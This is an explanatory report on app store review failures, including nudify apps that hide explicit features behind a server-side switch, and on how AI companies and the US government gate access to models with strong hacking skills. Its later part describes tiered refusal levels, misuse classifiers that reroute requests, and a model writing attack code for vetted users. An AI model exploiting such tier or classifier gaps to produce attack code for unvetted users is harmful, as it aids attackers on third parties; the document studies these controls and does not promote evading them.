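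The simplest way to get a forbidden app past review is to hide it behind a harmless one. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch" and gives the example of an app that looks like a simple game during review but contains a trigger that the developer can use after approval to show something illicit or fraudulent. Apple blocked or removed 23,823 apps for such tactics in 2022 and counted 17,000 in 2024. The fall could mean that fewer developers tried it or that more succeeded. Apple's automated tools look for executable code that could change an app after approval, but a developer doesn't need to send new code, because the forbidden part can be a web page that the app opens when it receives a signal from a server.

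### Nudify apps

In 2026 this last method became part of a larger failure involving "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude picture or video of them. Apple's guidelines already banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

In January the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group, searched the Apple and Google app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the apps it found, and others from a list supplied by CNBC, on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, counted 47 apps in Apple's store that could undress a woman and 55 in Google's, with 38 in both. One of them, DreamFace, made a clothed woman dance topless in response to a two-sentence request. Apple's store rated the app suitable for children aged nine. Apple told CNBC that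 it had removed 28 of the apps.

The group used a broad definition that included apps that put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, as well as those that made her naked. It reported 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue for the apps across both stores, but those totals include everyone who used a general video or face-swap app for something harmless, so they don't measure how many abusive images were made.

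Even so, many of these apps had not hidden anything. The group found them through Apple's own search and exposed them with one photo and a line of text, a test a reviewer could have done in a few minutes. App Review failed on these apps because nobody had made the obvious check of an image generator, which is whether it will undress people.

Nudify apps were still in the App Store after the January removals. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April, tested the first ten results of seven searches in each store. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, 18 of which could undress women. In three of the searches, the top result was an ad that Apple had sold for such an app. The store's autocomplete also suggested search terms that led to more of them. Apple removed 15 apps this time.

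A separate, larger test found the same weakness. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's stores by hand, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They could make deepfake nudes with 109, and another 16 refused only some attempts. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

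Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese news report based on 9to5Mac's coverage, links the change to the Tech Transparency Project's findings and the San Francisco case. Guideline 1.2, on user-generated content, now names intimate images shared without consent. According to Rechsteiner's *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (2026), this includes images made with AI, and apps must actively prevent and remove them or leave the store. A new guideline, 2.5.19, forbids developers to hide an app's real function during review and later switch on a function such as nudification. Developers who break it can lose both the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme. Moon's *Apple updates App Store rules* (2026) and AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update*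 (2026) also treat the changes as a crackdown on this kind of AI-generated imagery.

Guideline 2.5.19 mostly restates an existing rule. Apple's developer agreement already allowed it to expel anyone who hid functions from review, as Apple explained in 2023. The new text names the abuse and makes the rule harder to overlook, but it doesn't help reviewers find hidden functions.

Three days later the Tech Transparency Project published a third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). Its researchers used four accounts, each belonging to a supposed 13-year-old boy, and found 135 nudify apps across the two stores. One of the two Apple accounts had parental controls that limited it to apps suitable for his age and required a parent's approval. The researchers still downloaded 24 of the apps with that account, because the apps were rated suitable for 13-year-olds, and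 Apple never asked for the parent's approval, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). The age gate relied largely on what developers had told Apple about their own apps.

The researchers also noticed that apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from the stores. Removal prevents new downloads, but it is much weaker than revoking a company certificate, which stopped Facebook's app on phones that already had it.

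On 2 November WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains that hid sexual deepfake generators behind everyday services such as language lessons and workout coaching. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises how it worked. One of the apps, Viefur, offered to turn pet photos into human-style portraits, which users paid for with digital coins that were sold at about $4 for 130. Once installed, each app in the network sent a server the user's language, where the user had come from and a unique identifier. The server replied with an instruction to show either the innocent version or the explicit one.

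Paul Bouchaud, who investigated the network for the nonprofit AI Forensics, said one apparent trigger for the explicit version was arriving through an ad on Facebook or Instagram. Apple's reviewers don't arrive that way, so they would have seen pet portraits even in a longer review. Customers who clicked on the ad saw dozens of pornographic templates, some depicting sexual violence, and could upload a photo of a real person to insert into them.

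AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported that Apple removed 19 apps. The network's total of 400 also includes websites and apps on Google's store. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reported that investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

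The January and November cases call for different remedies. Apple could catch undisguised nudify apps by testing every app that edits pictures of people with a standard set of forbidden requests. To catch the disguised ones, it would have to reach apps the way customers do, through advertisements, from ordinary accounts and after release. Outsiders did this work in 2026. In each of the three cases where Apple's removals are known, it removed apps that outside investigators had found.

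### Models that App Review does not check

An ordinary photo editor contains the code for each of its effects, so Apple's tools can examine them all before release. An AI photo editor may contain little more than a text box and a connection to a model on another company's servers. Apple reviews the text box and can try a few requests, but it does not review the model, which can respond to any sentence a user types. The model's provider can also replace it without an update to the app.

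The developer may not know what the model can do either. In April the Tech Transparency Project tested the app Uncensored AI – No Filter Chat, which produced a topless picture of a clothed woman on request. The pictures came from Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The app's developer, Masaki Matsushita, told the group that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He said he had tightened the moderation settings, and he raised the app's age rating from 16 to 18.

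xAI's own Grok app refused the same kind of request in the group's tests. Apple had warned xAI earlier in the year that it would remove Grok from the store if the company continued to let people make such images, and it approved a new version only after xAI added safeguards, according to IT之家. Apple could therefore put pressure on a model's provider that had an app of its own to lose. But the safeguards in one app did not protect people from another app that used the same company's model with looser settings.

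Some of Apple's rules on disclosure and age affect apps that use remote AI. Developers must tell users and get their permission before an app shares their personal data with a third party's AI, according to 9to5Mac. Apps that offer software from outside the package Apple reviewed must identify content that exceeds the app's age rating and keep younger users away from it. These rules leave it to the developer to find out what the model will produce.

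Google asks for more evidence. Its Android Developers Blog (2026) advises developers to keep records of their safety tests, including proof that the models their apps call will refuse requests for explicit edits or deepfakes. Google also wants reviewers to have full access to paid AI features, which a free trial might not show. Reviewers can check this evidence, but the test records come from the developer and describe the model only as it was on the day of the test. Such records would not have exposed a network whose operators were lying, and Google's store had as many nudify apps as Apple's in the 2026 tests.

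Open-weight models can run without a provider. Some iPad apps, such as PocketPal AI, let the user download a model's weights from a public library and run the model on the device. Apple reviews the program that does the calculations, but the weights arrive later, as a file of numbers. Because the weights are data for an approved program to read, not executable code, the iPad does not require Apple's signature on them, and Apple's scan for code that could change an app's features is not aimed at them. Yet swapping one set of weights for another can change what the app will write or draw far more than most updates do. A ban on unreviewed weights would end most of these apps' harmless uses too.

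Apple's *About App Store security* describes review as one layer among several and says the store's security measures "can never be perfect". The other layers include the limits that iPadOS puts on every installed app, warnings in customer reviews, and the removal of apps found to be harmful. Apple argues that together these layers make widespread attacks too expensive for criminals who want money. It has also told the EU that nobody can expect the first review to succeed every time, because developers go to great lengths to hide malicious functions.

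This is a good answer for malware that attacks the iPad's owner, because the sandbox limits what a malicious app can steal and an owner who has lost money has every reason to complain. It works poorly for nudify apps, which harm somebody else. The owner chooses the photo and gives the app permission to read it, so the sandbox has nothing to block. A satisfied customer will not report the app and may rate it highly. The woman in the photo may never learn which app made the picture. Of the layers Apple lists, only review before release and removal afterwards remain. A model's provider could add another layer by refusing the request, but an app that runs downloaded weights has no such provider.

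## Were people safer inside the closed store?

On Android phones, apps from the official store were less likely to be harmful than apps from most other sources. There is less evidence for iPads. Thieves stole a very large number of Apple accounts from jailbroken devices in 2015, but those devices had lost several protections besides Apple's review. Nobody has measured how much the review alone improves safety.

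### Where Android phones pick up bad apps

Android is easier to study because owners can install apps from many sources, and security software can often identify each app's source. On an iPad, the sandbox stops one app from inspecting the others.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) tracked the apps on 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. The devices belonged to customers of a security company, whose software logged each app and usually the program that had installed it. The researchers counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it. This included malware, such as banking trojans, and nuisances, such as apps that push adverts into the notification bar. About 18% of the devices had at least one unwanted app during the four months.

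| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the source's app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Bloatware | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play had a very low rate of unwanted apps but delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installs, because it supplied 87% of all installs. For an owner choosing where to get an app, the rate is the relevant figure, and it favours Play. Someone trying to reduce the total should start with Play's own checks, since closing every other app store would have removed only about a tenth of the unwanted installs, and fewer if some users had found the same apps elsewhere.

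In the last column, each app file counts once, however many people installed it. Dividing a source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs takes popularity into account. By this measure, the other stores were about 2.4 times as risky as Play, instead of five times, and bloatware was nearly 20 times as risky. A ban on outside stores would not have protected anyone from bloatware, the researchers' word for apps of unclear purpose from phone makers and mobile networks that are usually preinstalled and install other apps.

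The other stores also differed greatly from each other. The rate was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 0.9% in the phone maker Vivo's, but 10.5% in the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% in Huawei's. A store can evidently keep most bad apps out without being the only one on the device. Copies of well-known apps are a common problem in the weaker stores. Netcraft, a company that gets fraudulent material taken offline, reports in *What Apple Is Afraid of* that it had over 21,000 apps removed from third-party Android stores in a year, many of them unauthorised clones.

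The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers had antivirus results for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true number of harmful files is probably higher. People also choose where they get their apps, and someone who opens an app file by hand may want the kind of app that antivirus products flag, such as a tool for removing the phone's restrictions.

Google's own figures are much larger. In August 2025 it reported on the Android Developers Blog that it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than from apps on Google Play. In *Android developer verification* (2026), Google raised the figure to over 90 times, without explaining whether it was comparing apps, installs or rates. The 2019 data showed a roughly sixfold difference for web downloads. Some of the gap may arise because Google counted only malware, while the 2019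 data also included nuisances. Google also runs the Play store and was justifying a new rule. Both sets of figures show a higher risk outside the store, but the 2019 study is the better guide to how much higher because its method is public.

### Cydia and the 225,000 stolen accounts

The closest comparison for Apple's devices is a 2011 paper by Egele, Kruegel and colleagues. *PiOS* examined 825 free iPhone apps from the App Store and 582 from Cydia, the installer for jailbroken devices. Their tool analysed the finished programs without running them. It mapped the possible paths through the code, then looked for one that led from reading private data to sending data over the internet, with no message to the user in between.

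The unofficial apps, from Cydia, were less likely to leak data than the App Store apps. The tool found code that could send out the device's unique ID in 21% of the App Store apps and 4% of the Cydia apps. It found code that could send out the device's location in 4% and 0.2%, although iOS prompted the owner for permission in those cases. Four App Store apps and one Cydia app could send data from the address book. Further checks confirmed leaks in 199 of the 205 apps the tool flagged.

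These numbers cover only code that the apps' developers wrote themselves. Of the 1,407 apps, 656 contained ready-made advertising and tracking code, which the researchers excluded because it routinely sent out the device ID.

The most likely reason for the difference is that many App Store developers ran businesses and wanted to know who used their apps, while a lot of Cydia's software was hobbyists' tweaks. The researchers did not match the apps by type, so the result does not show that review made privacy worse. But Apple's reviewers had approved many apps that sent private data without the user's consent, which Apple's rules prohibited.

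In 2011, Apple relied mostly on review to protect users' private data, because iOS had few technical limits on what an app could read. Gowalla, a social network, sent its developer the user's whole address book before the user had chosen any friends to invite. When the researchers reported this, Apple told them to discuss it with the developer. Apple had been stricter in 2009 with Storm8, whose games collected players' phone numbers. It removed the games and began rejecting any app that read the setting where the number was stored. Searching for one known setting is much easier than judging whether an app has a good reason to read the contacts. iPadOS now asks the owner for permission before an app can read contacts, so the operating system handles part of what review used to do.

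A count of leaky apps also doesn't measure how serious each leak is. The Cydia sample included a surveillance app that the company Mobile-Spy advertised for monitoring children or employees. The app uploaded the phone's browsing history and photos to the company's site, but it counts the same in the totals as a game that sends a device ID.

In 2015 a Chinese amateur group called WeipTech investigated suspicious tweaks and found a server holding over 225,000 valid Apple accounts with their passwords. Palo Alto Networks' *KeyRaider* describes the malware responsible, which infected jailbroken devices and may have affected users in 18 countries. The company believed this was the largest theft of Apple accounts by malware up to that time. According to SC Media's *iOS malware targets jailbroken devices, compromises 225K Apple accounts*, KeyRaider hooked into system processes and intercepted iTunes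 traffic containing the account name, password and device identifier. It could also hold a device to ransom.

An app on an ordinary iPad would have needed to exploit a security flaw to do this, because the sandbox would have kept it away from other programs' traffic. The researchers saw KeyRaider only in Cydia sources run by one Chinese site, Weiphone, so a jailbreaker who used other sources probably never encountered it. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 225,000 accounts without knowing how many people used Weiphone's sources. The case is compatible with the 2011 results. Most unofficial apps may have been harmless, but one malicious tweak could do far more damage than an App Store app because the jailbreak gave it access to the whole system.

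### What review adds to the sandbox

A US court made the most careful public attempt to separate the effect of review from that of the other protections. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued Apple over its control of app distribution and payments. In the 2021 *Epic v. Apple order*, the judge had to decide whether that control made users safer.

She identified four defences against malware on the iPhone: scans for known malware, certificates that tie an app to its developer, the sandbox, and App Review. The first three work wherever an app comes from. Epic's security expert, James Mickens, therefore argued that Apple did not need to control distribution, since the operating system provided the important protections and asked users for permission before giving an app access to anything sensitive.

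The judge accepted Apple's reply that users often grant apps permissions by mistake. A malicious app can pose as a dating service, ask for access to the user's photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The sandbox allows this because the user granted access. A human reviewer can check whether an app is what it claims to be and whether it needs the access it requests. The judge found that distributing apps through a single store improved security against malware, mainly by stopping such deception. It also helped filter out fraud, pirated apps and objectionable content.

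Apple's former head of app review testified that the review process's error rate was around 15% in 2015, which the judge considered relatively small. The judge did not separate bad apps approved from good apps rejected, so the figure does not measure how much malware got through.

The judge did not accept that these benefits required a single store. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, confirmed at trial that Apple could review an app and return it to the developer to distribute anywhere. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether several stores would review apps better than one, because more people would be looking, or worse, because each store would learn from fewer cases. The judge found both effects plausible and had no evidence of which was larger.

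Federighi also testified that the Mac, on which people can install software from anywhere, had more of a malware problem than the iPhone. But he acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on the Mac, and the judge gave his comparison little weight. So the low rate of malware on iPhones and iPads, the starting point for most of this debate, may seem low partly because Apple lacked the tools to measure it.

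A case from November 2026 involved the kind of deception that reviewers are supposed to catch. *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media about MySupport, an app from an Italian company that makes spyware for governments. The app was in the App Store for six months. It offered to diagnose problems with calls and mobile coverage, which gave it a believable reason to ask for access to the microphone and the phone's location. It could then record sound, track the phone and copy photos and videos. In some cases it also reached WhatsApp chats through a flaw in the sandbox. Apple removed the app after a warning from researchers.

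On Android, victims sideloaded the spyware from phishing sites rather than getting it from Google's store, according to TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026). Apple's restrictions made the attack harder because the spyware company needed a developer account and a disguise good enough to pass App Review, but a business with government customers could afford both.

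Heer (2026), in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months*, notes that outsiders do not know how unusual this case is. Tsai suspects there are many similar apps, because investigators keep finding them and have probably examined only a small part of the store. He is probably right that there are more, but investigators follow tips and suspicions instead of choosing apps at random, so nobody can use their finds to estimate a total.

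### Other stores on iPads and iPhones

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest technology companies, has required Apple to allow other app stores since 2024. These stores require at least iOS 17.4 on an iPhone or iPadOS 18 on an iPad, according to Apple's *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union*. Japan has had them since December 2025, and Brazil now has them too, but Apple's *About alternative app distribution* lists them only for iPhones in those two countries.

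Apple still checks every app in these stores through notarisation, which combines automated scans with human review. According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, an app must match its description and run without serious bugs. It must not contain malware, promote physical harm or collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apple leaves most decisions about content to each store. If Apple later finds known malware in a notarised app, it can stop the app from opening on devices that already have it.

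Notarisation can also keep out software that is not malware. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “App Marketplaces”* records that in 2024 Apple refused to notarise Mini vMac, a program that imitates an old Macintosh. That July, Apple also blocked the Epic Games Store, then temporarily allowed it within days.

Before the EU change that allowed alternative app stores, Apple warned that it would open "new avenues for malware, fraud and scams", according to MacRumors' *Apple Limiting Alternative App Stores and Payments to EU* (2024). About 18 months after the first stores became possible, Apple listed the harms so far in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025). Its specific examples were pornography apps, including one called Hot Tub, and gambling apps in places where they are illegal. Apple wrote that malware had become more likely, pointing to experience on "other mobile platforms", but it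 did not identify any infected iPhone or iPad, although it was urging regulators to reconsider the law and had good reason to mention one.

This is only weak evidence that the other stores are safe, because few people seem to use them. heise's *iPhone open only on paper* reports that the first of the stores is closing and that app downloads directly from websites are practically non-existent. If 200,000 people used such stores and one in 100,000 met a malicious app each year, there would be two victims a year, and they might never find out. More people may now use these stores, because in October 2026 Apple replaced its fee per install with a 5% commission on sales and let more companies run stores.

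Unlike someone who installs malware, an adult who installs Hot Tub gets what it advertises, so the concern is mainly about children. Age restrictions on the device block such apps, but Ask to Buy, which sends a child's requests to a parent for approval, does not work with stores other than Apple's. Apple's own store also contained sexual material, such as the nudify apps of 2026.

### Checking the developer instead of the app

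Google is adding a check to Android that mainly concerns who made an app. Since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from developers whose identity Google has verified. Google plans to extend this requirement in 2027 to all apps on certified Android devices worldwide, according to the timeline in its *Android developer verification*. Bayton's *Google Play developer verification* (2025) quotes Google's comparison of the check to an airport ID check. Verification makes it harder for developers to pass off a copy as a well-known app or to return under a new name after a ban, but it does not examine what an app contains.

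Owners can still install unregistered apps, either from a computer with a developer tool or on the phone through what Google calls an "advanced flow". According to the Android Developers Blog, this flow includes security checkpoints to protect people whom a scammer is pressuring to install something. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 20 devices without paying or showing official identification.

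The 2019 data give some reason to expect identity checks to help. Developers sign Android apps with keys they make themselves, without needing Google's approval. Kotzias and colleagues found that, of 4.1 million such keys, 86% had signed no unwanted apps and 13% had signed only unwanted apps. This split is partly automatic, because a key that has signed only one app must fall into one group or the other. The researchers also found that 1.8 million devices had apps signed with a test key that anyone can download with Android's source code. Some of these apps used the internal names of WhatsApp and Minecraft, which suggests they were imitations. Registration would tie such apps to a person or company.

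Verification would do less against a determined company. One developer in the study had spread its apps over many Google Play accounts so that some could survive if Google removed others. Two months is too short to judge the effect of verification.

### Separating the protections

Low malware on iPads could be due to human review, the sandbox, identity checks on developers, fast updates or careful users. In the comparisons above, several of these usually differ at once.

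| Where the app comes from | Review by Apple or Google | Sandbox | Developer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Full | Intact | Yes |
| Another store in the EU | Notarisation | Intact | Yes |
| Cydia, on a jailbroken device | None | Weakened | No |
| Android store outside Google Play, unverified developer | None | Intact | No |
| Android store outside Google Play, verified developer | None | Intact | Yes |

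The EU stores come closest to isolating the effect of review, but human reviewers still check their apps for malware and deception, so the comparison mostly tests Apple's rules on content and business. The KeyRaider malware is poor evidence about review because Cydia differs from the App Store in every column and people with jailbroken devices often put off updates. The last two rows could eventually show what identity checks achieve.

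Updates matter most for malware that breaks out of the sandbox, as UltraMob did to reach WhatsApp. An iPad gets Apple's updates wherever its apps come from, so comparing stores cannot measure the effect of updates. User caution probably doesn't explain Apple's record, since the judge in the Epic case found that people download apps "freely and without care" because they trust the App Store. But differences between users could explain some of the results on Android, where people who sideload may take more risks in general.

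The evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch some apps that lie about their purpose, which a sandbox cannot do once the user has given permission. How much malware they stop on iPads is unknown, but Apple could estimate it from two random samples. For the first, specialists would spend days examining each of 2,000 apps from the store. If ten were malicious, there would be roughly 11,000 malicious apps among the store's 2.2 million, with a plausible range of 5,000 to 20,000. The second, a sample of rejected submissions, would show roughly how many malicious apps review had kept out.

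## Who decides which AI models are released, and to whom?

In the United States, AI companies decide who may use most of their models. Since June 2026, the federal government has also influenced when the strongest models come out and who gets them first. Websites that distribute models from many developers are also gatekeepers. They are more like app stores, but they usually let anyone upload a model without prior approval.

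### Access at arm's length

The companies' gates follow an idea from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and results to publish or withhold. Toby Shevlane, of the University of Oxford, thought that question was too narrow, because a developer can also let people use a trained model without giving them a file they could copy. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

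Shevlane first described the weakness of publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, often gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the whole system, which still produced offensive replies. Shevlane concluded that no partial release would limit people to harmless uses.

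Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, and others are ordinary procedures. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet customers and reject those who plan to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. The iPad's secure boot chain serves the same purpose, because it prevents an altered operating system from starting.

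Shevlane considered putting such controls on users' own machines, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. He expected this to be "an uphill struggle" and preferred hosted models, which leave the developer in control after release. His main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and decided case by case on uses like social media posts. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller and weaker versions. Shevlane did not count this as an example because anyone who had a version could alter it.

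One objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to AI developers, who also have products to sell. Shevlane answered that somebody else could set the rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing the weights spreads power, because it lets everyone use the model but gives them no say in how others use it, and those who already have power may gain most. For example, having access to an AI surveillance system would not enable an employee to use it on the boss.

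This is a reasonable argument against treating open release as a solution to concentrated power, but it doesn't show that a company is a good judge of who deserves access. That decision depends on an outside body setting the rules, and in 2022 the US had no such body for AI models.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

AI companies have built their most elaborate access controls for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers have also hindered legitimate security work.

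Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, customers who verify their identity get fewer refusals. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*, individuals verify themselves through a ChatGPT web page and businesses go through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI was in a hurry partly because it expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to get a head start.

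In April OpenAI added higher tiers and began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes. Customers who gave further proof that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then current model that refused less. It could also examine a finished program for flaws or malware without access to the source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the levels as they stood in May:

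| Level | What the customer must show | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | General work, with standard safeguards on security requests |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetting and approval as a defender | Code review, malware analysis, ranking of vulnerabilities, checks on whether a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Stronger verification, with extra controls on the account | Attacks on systems whose owners have authorised a test |

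OpenAI illustrated the differences with two requests. In the first, a user asked for working attack code for a published flaw in a common web component. The ordinary model declined and offered to write a scanner for the flaw instead, while the model with Trusted Access wrote the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The user then asked to run the attack against a live server. The model with Trusted Access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live server and used it to break into the local test server.

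The second request is harder to judge, because OpenAI can't tell from a web address whether the server's owner has agreed to the test. It has to rely on what it knows about the customer and on the uses it has approved for them. With Trusted Access, the safeguards are still supposed to block credential theft, the release of malware and attacks on third parties.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top-tier model, mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and it is not much better at hacking. The skills are therefore already in the model that everyone uses. That makes the scheme cheap to run, but restricting access to the top tier is only as effective as the refusals in the public version.

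In addition to the identity check, the scheme has since 1 June required individuals who use the most permissive models to protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login method. Organisations can confirm that their own login system resists phishing. This makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account and use its access. OpenAI may also limit access for customers whose prompts it does not keep, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

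OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its answer is to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the decisions. Automated checks can admit far more people than a committee could, and they give a small firm with no contacts at OpenAI a better chance, although OpenAI still writes the criteria.

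### Project Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it warned that its Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It offered the model through Project Glasswing to companies responsible for software that much of the world relies on. Anthropic says the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Apple, which is itself a gatekeeper for consumer software. It says it also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

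By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 new organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The flaws found are good evidence that the model helps defenders, but nobody has measured how many attacks Anthropic prevented by withholding the model from everyone else.

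There was no open application process at first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its model. Security companies compete on how quickly they find flaws, so a company without the model could lose customers to one that has it. Selective access lets the AI companies earn money from abilities they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

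In June Anthropic released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5. It offered the same model to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

The safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for potential misuse. They cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects one of these, Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.8 model answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

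Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards broad so that it could release the model sooner. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who used the model to write letters or build websites. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, so a working biologist would have triggered the safeguards routinely.

Later versions kept the same split. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page current in late November, describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as one model and says that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. On a broad test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, a small gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

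Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the scheme, which is for customers on paid plans, has had three tiers instead of one since 6 October. Anthropic lets every user review code for security problems, look for flaws in their own source code and patch known ones. Analysing malware or checking whether a flaw can be exploited may trigger the classifiers, and people who do this work professionally can apply to the scheme through an online portal.

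Some customers benefit from Mythos without being able to use it freely. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests patches. Other security companies are building the model into their own products. A bank that wants its own code checked doesn't need a model that will attack any address it types. These products limit what customers can ask for, so they are closer to Shevlane's original idea than vetted accounts are.

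Customers also give up some privacy to use Mythos, because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It plans to offer an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records stored on the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, it lets some verified security customers keep an existing arrangement under which it stores nothing.

### Executive Order 14409

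The federal government's scheme dates from 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 instructed several agencies to create the following process within 60 days:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure a model's hacking abilities.
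2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
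4. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before public release, and no rule on how long the partners should have exclusive access. Section 3(c) also rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can therefore stay out of the scheme altogether, whereas in China public AI services need official approval.

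The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered model. The secrecy makes sense because attackers would learn from published tests which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to every company.

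The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible problems. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Spies could also target federal computers that hold details of unreleased models. In return, participating companies may get closer help with security from defence and civilian agencies.

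### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, before the agencies had finished designing the process, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies. The model came in three versions, of which Sol was the most powerful. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a public message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. Altman called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request.

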